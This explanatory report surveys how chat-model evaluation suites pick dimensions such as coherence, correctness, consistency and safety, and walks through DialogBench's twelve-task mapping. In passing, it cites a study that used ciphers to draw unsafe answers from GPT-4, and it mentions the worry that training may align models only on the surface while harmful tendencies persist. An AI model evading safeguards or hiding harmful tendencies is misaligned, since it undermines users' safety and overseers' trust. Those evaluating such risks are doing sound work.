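# Choosing evaluation dimensions for chat models: coherence, correctness, consistency and safety, and the tasks that stand for them

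## What is an evaluation dimension, and what connects it to a task?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation over several turns. Researchers compare chat models with evaluation suites, which are collections of tests that every model takes under the same conditions. Many suites report results under broad names such as coherence, correctness, consistency and safety. Each of these names is an evaluation dimension, a quality that the suite's designers claim to score. Designers cannot measure a quality like coherence directly, so they give the model tasks, such as picking the best of several replies, naming the emotion in a message, or flagging an insult, and treat the results as a measure of the quality.

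Suites use several dimensions because a single total can hide what a developer needs to fix. Suppose a user is writing questions for a pub quiz, and the model correctly says early on that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Six turns later the user asks for a question about Sydney, and the model suggests, "Which Australian city is both the national capital and the home of a famous opera house?" The reply is fluent, on topic and harmless, but it is false and contradicts what the model wrote earlier. A rater who gives one point each for coherence, correctness, consistency and safety would give it two out of four. A reply that was accurate and consistent with the earlier turns, but ignored the request and insulted the user, would get the same score, even though the developer would have to fix quite different problems.

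### From a name to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", which this report calls a dimension and psychologists call a "construct". A task is a kind of problem with a rule for what counts as a good answer. A metric is the calculation that turns the answers into a score. The paper's example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is exact match, the share of answers identical to the answer key.

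Researchers use GSM8K's word problems as a proxy for reasoning because success on them is easier to measure. The proxy is imperfect because solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model may fail on either. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". A score that is good evidence for a narrow claim can therefore be poor evidence for a broader one. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is said to measure.

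Between the name and the task there is a step that designers often skip. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels, adapting a framework that Adcock and Collier published for the social sciences in 2001:

- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a word.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could count, with a rule for combining the counts.
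- The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that do the counting: annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out.

"Consistency" shows how much can happen on the way down. Here are two invented tests that start from the same word.

| Level | Test 1: contradictions | Test 2: rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Whatever people mean by a consistent conversation partner: no contradictions, a steady persona, stable answers, an even tone | The same |
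| Systematized concept | No statement in a reply conflicts with the model's own earlier statements in that conversation | The model gives equivalent answers to questions that differ only in wording |
| Measurement instrument | 200 conversations of twelve turns; annotators mark every conflicting reply; the score is the share of conversations with no mark | 300 questions in five wordings each; a program compares the answers; the score is the share of questions with five matching answers |
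| Measurement | 188 of 200, or 94% | 213 of 300, or 71% |

Both tests are reasonable, and a suite could label either result "consistency". A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would lose no points on either test. Neither test covers persona or tone.

The levels also help sort complaints. Someone who says a steady persona matters more than stable trivia answers is disputing the systematized concept, while someone who says tired annotators overlook contradictions in long conversations is disputing the instrument, a problem better annotators would fix. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the two disputes lets users, policymakers and affected groups debate the concept without reading scoring code. They also point out that a score depends on the sample behind it. A 94% from quiz chats may not carry over to conversations about medication.

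They say machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to use their own ideas of what the word covers. Workers could disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and the resulting score would mix their answers.

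### Four ways to attach evidence to a dimension

The most common way to connect a dimension to tasks is to group several tasks under it and report their results, often as an average. DialogBench, a 2023 suite, did this with twelve tasks across the four dimensions named above. The great advantage is that the designer controls the test items. For instance, the designer can write a conversation in which one of the candidate replies contradicts an earlier turn, and mark the model's choice against a key. The weakness is that the score's meaning depends on the task mapping, my term for the assignment of tasks to dimensions. If no task under consistency involves persona, the consistency score doesn't measure whether a model keeps to its persona, and readers can't tell this from the score. Also, a model that can choose a consistent reply from a list may not write consistent replies of its own.

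A second route is to compute the same metrics on every task. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) paired 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, with seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They filled 98 of the 112 cells in the resulting grid. Eight of the empty cells are for bias and toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text of its own to check. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness in two summarization scenarios. The team left these out in part because it doubted that altering the input would give valid measurements for long written answers.

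The grid shows trade-offs that separate tests would hide, because every metric applies to the same inputs. HELM measures robustness as worst-case accuracy after changes to the input, such as added typos. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, the accuracy of one model of the time fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under such changes. But a metric can only detect behaviour that the scenario provokes. Liang and colleagues found little toxicity on the core scenarios, but much more when they gave the models toxic prompts from a dataset built for the purpose. A low toxicity score on ordinary question answering is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a hostile conversation. The team also added 26 targeted scenarios for specific skills and risks, which in effect reintroduced task families.

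With a rubric, the third route, a person or a language model reads a free-form reply and scores it against written criteria. A language model in this role is an LLM judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased from five political positions. The judge looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
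- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side only
- declining to engage without good reason

It then gives a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. A rubric can assess qualities that an answer key can't, such as loaded wording in an otherwise accurate paragraph. But it misses whatever its writers left out, and its scale has no natural zero. Even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so part of an older model's score of 0.107 may reflect the strictness of the judge.

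A designer can compare paired replies to find faults that don't show in any single reply. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. A judge then compared the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score badly, although a reader might find nothing wrong with the bullet points alone. The comparison misses any fault that both replies share, so two equally false essays would count as even-handed. The results also depend on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second judge, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. And because each prompt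 got a single reply, the test could not detect whether a model drifted or contradicted itself later in a conversation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published results on what they called political bias, but OpenAI scored each reply against an ideal, while Anthropic scored the difference between two replies. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias "might show quite different results".

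### Checking that a score fits its name

A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure, and only those. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that the definition leaves out a familiar pattern, calling them "inspirational". For the rewording test above, we would ask whether stable trivia answers are an important part of consistency, and whether the score also depends on something else, such as knowing the trivia. Answering these questions takes judgement and knowledge of the subject, because they can't be settled by calculation.

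Evidence of convergence and discrimination, by contrast, comes from the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics as an example. Convergence means that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discrimination means that tests of different dimensions agree less than tests of the same one. If mathematics scores track geography or history trivia scores just as closely as they track each other, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

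Researchers disagree somewhat about how much less. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires reasoning scores to be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct abilities such as social intelligence. That looks too strict for language models, which tend to be good or bad at many things together. Kearns cites two earlier studies in which the average correlation between any two tests was 0.56 and 0.73. The relative standard, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) use in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, is more workable.

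They also change what a test has to agree with. In the social sciences, a researcher checks a new test against one that others have already validated. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated in this way, so Desai and colleagues compare all the benchmarks that share a dimension with one another. They measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. The table illustrates the arithmetic with five invented models. It gives each model's score, with its rank in brackets, on the two consistency tests and on a test of correctness.

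| Model | Contradictions | Rewording | Factual quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 (1) | 71 (2) | 60 (3) |
| B | 88 (2) | 80 (1) | 45 (4) |
| C | 79 (3) | 66 (3) | 75 (1) |
| D | 70 (4) | 52 (5) | 66 (2) |
| E | 62 (5) | 58 (4) | 40 (5) |

For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

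The differences between the two consistency tests are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 (signs do not matter once squared), so the squares add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The differences between the contradiction test and the quiz are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the squares add up to 16 and ρ = 0.2. For the rewording test and the quiz, the squares add up to 24 and ρ = −0.2. The consistency tests correlate strongly with each other and barely with the quiz, which is the pattern a designer hopes for.

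These correlations depend only on the order of the models. If Model A scored 99 on the contradiction test instead of 94, every correlation would stay the same, so two tests can rank models identically even if the gaps between scores are tiny on one and large on the other. Five models is also a very small sample; Desai and colleagues used 53. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 8 have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any fixed ranking, so two unrelated tests would look this similar about one time in fifteen.

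A low correlation between two tests of the same dimension is hard to interpret. One test may be faulty, or both may be sound measures of different things that share a name, as the contradiction and rewording tests could well be. A high correlation can also mislead, because it may come from a shared format or scorer, which is called a method effect. If both consistency tests were multiple-choice, models that handle multiple-choice questions well would score highest on both, however consistent they were. As a remedy, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring every quality by every method, then checking whether the scores group by quality or by method. Benchmark designers have seldom varied their methods so systematically.

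The remaining kinds of validity need other evidence:

- Face validity asks only whether a test looks reasonable.
- Ecological validity concerns its resemblance to real use.
- Predictive validity is the power of the scores to forecast something outside the test, such as how often users catch a deployed model contradicting itself.
- Hypothesis validity asks whether the scores bear out what researchers already know about the quality.
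- Consequential validity covers the effects of using the test at all, including what developers neglect because no score depends on it.

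## Where do evaluation suites get their dimensions?

Most designers take their dimensions from one of four sources: the questions researchers have long asked human raters, published statements of how an assistant should behave, records of real conversations, or the needs of the people who will use the model. Statisticians can also extract dimensions from many models' scores, but they need existing tests to start from. The choice of source largely determines which faults a suite can find, before anyone writes a task.

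### Questions for human raters

The builders of early chatbots asked people to rate conversations, because a message like "How was your weekend?" has too many good replies to list in an answer key. Each team drew up its own list of qualities to rate, and DialogBench's dimensions come from this practice. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) gathered eighteen qualities, most of them from earlier studies, whereas their previous metric, *USR* (2020), had covered five. Crowdworkers answered eight questions about single replies and ten about whole conversations. Of the 124 conversations, 40 were with Google's chatbot Meena, 44 were with an older bot called Mitsuku, and 40 were between two people.

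The list includes coherence, correctness and consistency. Coherence concerns the flow of the whole conversation, and consistency concerns whether the bot's information stays the same throughout. "Correct" means that the bot understood the conversation, not that its statements are true. In the pub-quiz chat described earlier, the model understood that the user wanted a question about Sydney. A rater could therefore mark its reply correct even though it made Sydney the national capital, and could record the mistake only under the consistency question. None of the eighteen questions is about safety.

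Mehri and Eskenazi also measured how well each rater's answers correlated with the average of the others'. The correlation was 0.81 for coherence but only 0.56 for consistency. They suspect this is because raters could answer "somewhat" for coherence but only yes or no for consistency. Another likely reason is that raters found so few inconsistencies (Meena passed 95% of the time and the humans 98%) that a few stray answers lowered the correlation a lot.

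Definitions varied even more across the wider field. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers with human evaluations from two specialist meetings on text generation, covering 2000 to 2019. The papers used 204 names for the qualities they rated. Grouping the evaluations by what the raters had apparently judged left 71 distinct qualities. The same name often covered several of them, with 15 meanings for "fluency", 8 for "coherence" and 4 for "correctness". Coherence could mean that the sentences came in a sensible order, that the content was appropriate, or that the text was fluent and grammatical. Three of the four meanings of correctness concerned whether the output matched the system's input, such as a table of data, rather than whether it was true of the world, and the fourth was appropriateness.

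Readers often could not tell which meaning applied, because 279 of the 478 evaluations lacked a definition and 311 lacked the question shown to raters. The figure of 71 is rough for the same reason. When Howcroft and colleagues tested their own annotators on ten other papers, even the five who agreed most scored only 0.25 for agreement on which quality was being evaluated, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

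The list of popular qualities has since changed. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 of them. In dialogue research, fluency and informativeness have become much less common as criteria, probably because current models do well on both. The spread of LLM judges has made helpfulness and non-toxicity more common. By 2025, more papers used LLM judges than human raters (46% against 43%). In a sample of 50 papers that two people checked by hand, only 21–36% of the mentions of an automatic metric stated which quality it measured.

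Newer lists for human raters also include more dimensions about the impression a chatbot makes. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, part of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), to predict students' ratings of chatbots on ten dimensions: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and an overall rating. Students answered separate questions about whether the chatbot seemed skilled, talented and capable. It is hard to see how they would keep these apart, and the organisers gave their baseline judge, a small Llama model, almost identical instructions for skill and talent.

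That baseline beat both competing teams, with an average correlation of 0.17 with the students' ratings. This average ignores minus signs, and it falls to 0.12 when the negative correlations for trust, skill and proactivity are counted as negative. The competition allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so weak judges may partly explain the low correlations. The organisers also suspect that some entrants scored certain dimensions backwards because the definitions were inconsistent.

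One way to avoid the vagueness of rating a quality such as consistency from 1 to 5 is to count specific behaviours instead. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which annotators go through a conversation turn by turn and mark whether each of sixteen behaviours occurs. These include the bot contradicting itself, misremembering what the user said, getting a fact wrong, ignoring the user and insulting someone. The score for each behaviour is the share of the bot's turns that show it. The researchers expected a yes-or-no question about a described event to leave less room for personal taste than a rating. Before starting, annotators practised on three prepared conversations for each task, and only those who made few mistakes on the last one could continue.

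The researchers tested the method on 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 turns each. They compared it with ratings of single turns, ratings of whole conversations, and side-by-side comparisons of two conversations. Annotators agreed more about most of the behaviours than about most of the ratings and comparisons. The behaviour counts were also better at telling the bots apart on consistency:

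| Method | Pairs of bots with a significant difference, out of 6 | Median minutes per conversation, all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Counting self-contradictions | 5 | 15.2 |
| Rating the consistency of each turn | 2 | 19.9 |
| Rating the consistency of the whole conversation | 2 | 2.8 |
| Choosing the more consistent of two conversations | 1 | 4.4 |

Splitting a quality into behaviours also showed that those behaviours can give different results. Self-contradictions distinguished five pairs of bots, while contradictions of the user distinguished only one. The count of antisocial replies distinguished none, because the students chatting with the bots were cooperative and the bots almost never insulted them. HELM's ordinary questions similarly drew little toxicity.

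In the study, the bots' use of knowledge was a poor predictor of how good participants thought a conversation was, although common-sense mistakes were one of the strongest predictors. Designers who kept only the qualities that predict overall ratings might therefore drop factual accuracy, even though users may rely on the answers. They might also give little weight to consistency, which contributed less to the overall impression than any of the other nine whole-conversation qualities in Mehri and Eskenazi's data. Both results come from casual chat, where a wrong answer has no consequences for the rater.

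### Statements of how an assistant should behave

Developers can also start from the behaviour they want, whether or not a rater would notice its absence. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The choice was practical, since these criteria are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what people want from an AI that acts as intended. The paper also calls them subtle and ambiguous, and notes that they can conflict, for instance when a user asks for help with something that would harm others.

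Scores depend on how designers define helpfulness when a request is harmful. Under the 2021 definition, a helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task unless the task is harmful, so refusing to plan a burglary doesn't lower its helpfulness score. If a designer defined helpfulness as doing what the user asks, the same refusal would lower the helpfulness score and raise the harmlessness score. The two dimensions would then appear to trade off partly because of how they were defined.

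To test the norms, the researchers gave models sets of possible responses and counted how often the models chose the better one. As with picking a consistent reply from a list, choosing well doesn't guarantee that a model will write good replies itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which calls the three-part definition pragmatic, raises the related worry that its training techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that show up in subtler contexts.

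Usage policies make norms more concrete. Model providers publish rules about what people may not do with their products, and a designer can write test requests for each rule. Shared hazard lists can be used similarly. DSTC12 had a separate safety competition, in which a reply was unsafe if it violated any of seven categories on a list from the industry consortium MLCommons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass harm, suicide and self-harm, and hate. With such a list, annotators who disagree about a reply can at least refer to the same category.

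However, anything outside the seven categories counts as safe, including a confidently wrong dose of an ordinary medicine or a refusal to answer a harmless question. Local norms are another difficulty. On a general multilingual test, the best classifier in the competition scored 0.96, meaning it would rank a random unsafe reply above a random safe one 96% of the time. On replies that might breach the cultural norms or laws of particular places, the best score was 0.51, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o labelled this second test and one person checked the labels, so labelling errors may explain some of the low score.

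Norms of this kind also give little guidance on ordinary conversation. "Helpful" could cover coherence and consistency, but it could also cover almost anything else a user wants.

### Patterns in real conversations

Other designers look for dimensions in what users and chatbots do. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, studied two collections of real chatbot conversations together with theories of classroom dialogue from educational psychology. They arrived at three broad abilities, which they divided into seven narrower ones and then into thirteen tasks:

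- Perceptivity is the use of context, such as remembering earlier details, working out what "it" refers to, and noticing a change of topic.
- Adaptability is responding to new requests and feedback, which includes rephrasing, reasoning, and correcting a mistake.
- Interactivity is taking the initiative, by asking the user to clarify a vague request or by keeping the conversation going.

The real conversations shaped the categories, but GPT-4 wrote the test items. It produced more than 1,000 candidates for each task, and the team kept only those that all five annotators judged to be high quality, 1,388 dialogues in total. A judge scores each of the model's turns from 1 to 10, and the dialogue receives the lowest of these scores because the team reasoned that a single bad reply can spoil a conversation.

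The taxonomy groups tasks differently from the more familiar dimensions. Remembering what the user said comes under perceptivity, and standing by a correct answer when the user wrongly objects comes under adaptability, although another designer could reasonably file both under consistency. None of the thirteen tasks is about safety. The conversations could have supplied material for a safety task, since people ask chatbots for harmful things, but the team was looking for skills that multi-turn dialogue requires.

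Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, started from failures instead. Reviewers read conversations in which a large Chinese chatbot had gone wrong, and summarised the recurring causes as six mechanisms:

- forgetting a constraint that the user mentioned early and in passing
- missing some of the many instructions that have built up over the conversation
- using a value, such as a price, that the user has since changed
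- picking the wrong object when the user describes it by several conditions
- taking action before the agreed conditions are met
- connecting a word like "it" to something recent when the user means something much earlier

To check how many of the chatbot's problems these six mechanisms covered, the team then used a language model to help label 1,875 conversations that had not been used to define them. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 conversations (72.2%), of which 643 (47.5%) matched one of the mechanisms. Most of the others involved hallucinations, technical failures, gaps in expertise, or problems with safety and refusals.

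The 72.2% comes from a sample of conversations that a filter had picked out as likely to contain problems, so it is not the chatbot's overall failure rate. The 47.5% may understate how often the mechanisms occur, because the labeller recorded only the most serious problem in each conversation. Still, an audit like this is rare, and it gives readers a rough estimate of what the dimensions leave out, which a list of rating questions or norms usually doesn't provide.

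The finished benchmark has 209 newly written tasks, each between 12 and 76 turns long. In one, the user mentions in the second turn that the couch is covered in cat hair. After some forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are deadly to cats. To pass, the model must leave out every flower toxic to cats, including tulips and hyacinths. Ye and colleagues call this dimension constraint memory, but the task also requires knowledge of plants. Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and identified lilies as dangerous, but still recommended other toxic flowers.

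The scoring reflects the idea that some mistakes make a response useless. Each task has a checklist of weighted items, and the main score, called importance, is

importance = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items).

A stricter score counts only responses that meet every item. Three of the six groups of tasks also have a gate, a single requirement that sets both scores to zero if the response fails it. Suppose the flower task had a gate for toxic plants and four other items with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A safe list that missed only the item with weight 2 would get 80% on the score weighted by importance and zero on the strict score. A list that included lilies would fail the gate and get zero on both. The other three groups have no gate because their errors accumulate gradually, as when a response has to follow dozens of formatting rules, and a gate would give a response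 with one error the same zero as a response with twenty.

Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations between May and July 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, averaged 77.2% for importance but only 41.1% on the strict score. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a model that met each of 50 independent items 98% of the time would meet all 50 in only 36% of its attempts. The team also picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult for models. The 41.1% is therefore good evidence that strong models still make mistakes on hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in ordinary long conversations.

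### The needs of a particular use

A hospital choosing a model may care little about how it compares on average across all conversations. In *DICE*, Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025) propose that the people who will deploy a model should choose most of the dimensions to suit their use. They suggest five that apply everywhere: faithfulness to instructions, coherence, robustness to rewording, honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and efficiency.

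Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave accuracy out of the general list because many tasks, such as brainstorming or creative writing, have no right answer. They also leave out "helpful, honest and harmless" because these categories are too broad to describe behaviour precisely. Narrower versions of both can still be used to test a model for a specific purpose. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist who wants a model to carry out preliminary assessments tests whether it prevents harm, avoids flattery that reinforces delusions, diagnoses accurately, accepts corrections and lets a human step in. In another, a school that wants a model to act as a teaching assistant tests it for knowledge of school subjects, fit with the school's way of teaching, adherence to the teacher's marking scheme and the ability to explain a grade.

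The same behaviour can be good in one setting and bad in another. A clinic would want a model to give similar answers however a patient words the question, while a novelist may prefer variety. Shrivastava and Aoyagui therefore advise against a simple average of scores and suggest that each user set their own weights.

*DICE* is a position paper and reports no experiments, so it leaves open whether people can choose good dimensions for themselves. It predicts difficulty in finding suitable test data, keeping it up to date, and settling conflicts between people with different goals. The dimensions can also depend on who chooses them. In the clinic example, the psychiatrist sets them, and a patient might add others, such as privacy or not feeling dismissed.

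### Coverage, stability and agreement

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each of DialogBench's four dimensions in the sources above. Only some of them use the names themselves.

| Source | Coherence | Correctness | Consistency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and Eskenazi | Flow of the whole conversation | Understanding the conversation | Stable information throughout | None |
| ABC-Eval | Not ignoring the user or going off topic | No errors of fact or common sense | No contradictions of itself or the user | No insults, hate or vulgarity |
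| Helpful, honest and harmless | Part of helpfulness at most | Part of honesty | Part of helpfulness at most | Harmlessness |
| MT-Bench-101 | Following references and changes of topic | Mathematical and general reasoning | Remembering details; keeping a correct answer under pressure | None |
| Hy-MultiTurn | Resolving distant references | Using the latest values | Respecting earlier constraints | Only inside some tasks, such as the toxic flowers |
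| DICE | Making sense, being logical and relevant | If the use requires it | Stable answers to reworded prompts | If the use requires it |

Safety has the patchiest coverage, and the only source that makes it a central dimension contains little about conversation. The meaning of correctness varies most, from understanding the user to solving equations. A designer who wants all four dimensions will probably have to combine sources, for example taking safety from a hazard list and consistency from conversation logs. But the scores would then have different kinds of justification, and their average would be hard to interpret.

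Dimensions from these sources also go out of date at different rates. "Helpful, honest and harmless" can stay the same for years while providers rewrite the policies that define "harmless", so two harmlessness scores from different years may not be comparable. Rating questions stay useful as long as models differ on them, and models differ less in fluency than they once did. Dimensions based on failure mechanisms may go out of date even faster, because developers can train models to avoid those failures. A clinic's dimensions need revising whenever the clinic changes what it uses the model for.

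Narrow definitions have a clear advantage in how consistently judges apply them. Three LLM judges from different companies agreed on 94% of their paired yes-or-no verdicts about Hy-MultiTurn's checklist items, and ABC-Eval's annotators agreed more about most behaviours than about ratings. But people who agree on how to apply a definition can still dispute whether remembering a cat for forty turns is what "consistency" should mean.

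## How did DialogBench turn four dimensions into twelve tasks?

Ou, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built *DialogBench* to measure how human-like chat models are. They argue that existing suites mostly tested models as assistants, for example on exam knowledge or following instructions. They wanted to test what helps a chatbot form a long-term connection with its users, such as noticing emotions, keeping to a personality and giving friendly replies that fit the conversation.

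### Choosing the dimensions

Ou and colleagues started from coherence, consistency, diversity and fluency, which they describe as the main dimensions for judging whether a chatbot is human-like. They dropped diversity and fluency because language models had made great progress on both. They added correctness and safety because, in their view, people now expected more of models in these areas.

Ou and colleagues report no measurements of the progress in diversity and fluency. They also give little support for the two additions. They cite Yuan and colleagues on using ciphers to get unsafe answers out of GPT-4, and Cheng and colleagues on GPT-4 as a data analyst, but neither study is about what people want from a conversation.

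The source for the original four dimensions is also puzzling. Ou and colleagues cite *USR*, in which annotators rated whether a reply was understandable, natural, interesting and a valid continuation of the conversation, whether it used a given fact, and how good it was overall. "Valid continuation" is close to coherence and "natural" is close to fluency, but *USR* has no separate rating for consistency or diversity. The other 2020 paper by Mehri and Eskenazi includes coherence and consistency among its eighteen qualities, so Ou and colleagues may have cited the wrong paper.

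*USR* also describes a way to check whether a list of dimensions is complete. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression to predict a reply's overall rating from its other five ratings, and the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the actual overall ratings. They concluded that the five qualities left out little that mattered. But they had instructed annotators to base the overall rating on their other answers, which makes the result weaker evidence of completeness. Still, Ou and colleagues ran no comparable check, and DialogBench has no overall conversation rating that its tasks could predict.

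### Assigning the tasks

With the dimensions settled, the team looked for existing dialogue tasks that focused on each one. The table shows the full mapping.

| Dimension | Task | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Dialogue infilling | A missing utterance that fits what comes before and after it |
| Coherence | Multi-turn response generation | A coherent next reply |
| Correctness (closed scenario) | Slot filling | A specific detail from the dialogue, such as a date or a place |
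| Correctness (closed scenario) | Intent classification | What a speaker wants to do |
| Correctness (closed scenario) | Knowledge-grounded response generation | An informative reply based on the dialogue and a background text |
| Correctness (open scenario) | Commonsense-aware response generation | A reply that uses common sense correctly |
| Consistency (personalization) | Emotion detection | How a speaker feels about a particular event |
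| Consistency (personalization) | Relation classification | How the speakers know each other, for instance as neighbours or colleagues |
| Consistency (personalization) | Personality-grounded response generation | A reply that suits a given personality |
| Consistency (semantic) | Dialogue summarization | A summary of the main points |
| Consistency (semantic) | Dialogue natural language inference | Whether part of the dialogue implies a given statement, contradicts it, or does neither |
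| Safety | Offensive detection | Whether the dialogue contains uncivil, discriminatory or aggressive content |

The reasons for these choices vary in strength. Ou and colleagues picked the two coherence tasks because dialogue researchers often work on them, which doesn't show that the tasks cover coherence. For correctness, they followed a survey of language models by Zhao and colleagues and separated closed scenarios, where everything the model needs is in the dialogue or a supplied text, from open ones, where the model has to use what it learned in training. The team calls its three closed tasks representative, and chose common sense for the open scenario because a human-like chatbot needs it. Only one of the four correctness tasks is therefore meant to test knowledge from training.

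Ou and colleagues divide consistency into "personalization" and "semantic" consistency, citing a survey by Huang, Zhu and Gao (2019), *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*. But Huang and colleagues name three kinds of consistency, which require a chatbot to keep to its persona, keep to its style of speaking, and fit the context of the conversation. Their example of a failure is a bot that says it is a boy and, one question later, that it is a girl. They discuss emotion detection under two other headings: semantics, which includes understanding the user, and interactiveness, which concerns social goals such as entertaining people.

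DialogBench has no task for style, and it moves emotion detection into consistency. The stated reason is that real human interaction requires people to perceive emotions, follow a personality and maintain relationships. This is a good reason to include emotion detection in a test of human-likeness, but it doesn't explain why emotion detection should count as consistency. The argument for the semantic tasks is more direct: a model that understands what a conversation implies is better able to give replies that agree with it.

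The choice of safety task depended most on GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the team used to write the test. In the preprint *DialogBench* (2023), Ou, Lu and colleagues observe that other researchers had listed "toxic content generation" among GPT-4's limitations, and say they therefore gave priority to detecting offensive language, a task at which GPT-4 is expert. The quoted phrase could mean that GPT-4 produced toxic text too readily, or that it was poor at producing toxic text when a test needed some. The second reading better explains why they chose a detection task, and it fits their remark that GPT-4's safety protocol made it hard to generate even unfriendly dialogues.

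On either reading, the task stands for safety partly because GPT-4 could write and check items for it. A test of how models respond to dangerous requests would have needed examples of those requests, and probably some harmful replies among the answer options. Ou and colleagues acknowledge more generally that using GPT-4 to generate the data limited which dimensions and tasks they could select.

### Writing the items

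DialogBench uses new conversations written by GPT-4 because most real ones, whether from social networks or public datasets, had probably already appeared in models' training data. A model might have remembered an answer instead of working it out. The team also wanted to be able to replace items often, and having people write new ones was expensive.

For each task, the researchers gave GPT-4 a long prompt with the cover story that they were testing human data annotators. The prompt defined the task and required a dialogue of at least ten turns, where a turn is one utterance from each speaker. GPT-4 then had to add a question, the answer options, an explanation and the correct answer, in that order, so that it worked towards the answer step by step. The prompts in the preprint also require options that are hard to tell apart. For example, wrong summaries should contradict the dialogue, add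 information or leave out something important.

GPT-4 didn't always follow these instructions. The dialogues average between 6.4 and 9.1 turns, depending on the task, although every prompt asked for at least ten.

Early batches also showed three biases, which the team tried to correct:

- **Topics.** The first dialogues covered 110 domains, but the three most common accounted for 55% of the items. The team therefore specified 20 domains, ten from daily life (such as cooking, travel and household chores) and ten from professional knowledge (such as physics, economics and medicine).
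- **Tone.** GPT-4 wrote almost no unfriendly dialogues. The team told it to give both speakers random personalities, some of them unfriendly, so that some conversations would include quarrels, irony or insults.
- **Answer positions.** GPT-4 didn't spread the correct answers evenly over the options, and several of the models under test favoured particular positions. The team shuffled the answers.

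The correction for tone led to conflicting instructions in the safety task. The prompt first specifies whether the dialogue should contain offensive remarks. Then, like the other tasks' prompts, it invites GPT-4 to create unfriendly characters who say offensive things, even when the dialogue is supposed to be inoffensive. An offensive dialogue has at most one offensive turn, and the remark can't be literally offensive, so some items may be hard to label, even for people.

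Every task uses multiple-choice questions, including those with "generation" in their names. In knowledge-grounded response generation, for example, the model picks a reply written by GPT-4. Ou and colleagues say in the preprint that a dialogue test should ideally have models write their own replies. They decided against this because there was no reliable way to score free replies, and because tasks such as slot filling and reply writing would need different metrics. They considered using GPT-4 as a judge, but thought a fair comparison would require showing it every model's reply at once, which might exceed its input limit.

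Most tasks have four options, so random guessing would score 25% on them. Natural language inference has three options (33%) and offensive detection has two (50%), which brings the average chance score to about 28%. A model that scores 50% on both emotion detection and offensive detection is well above chance only on the first.

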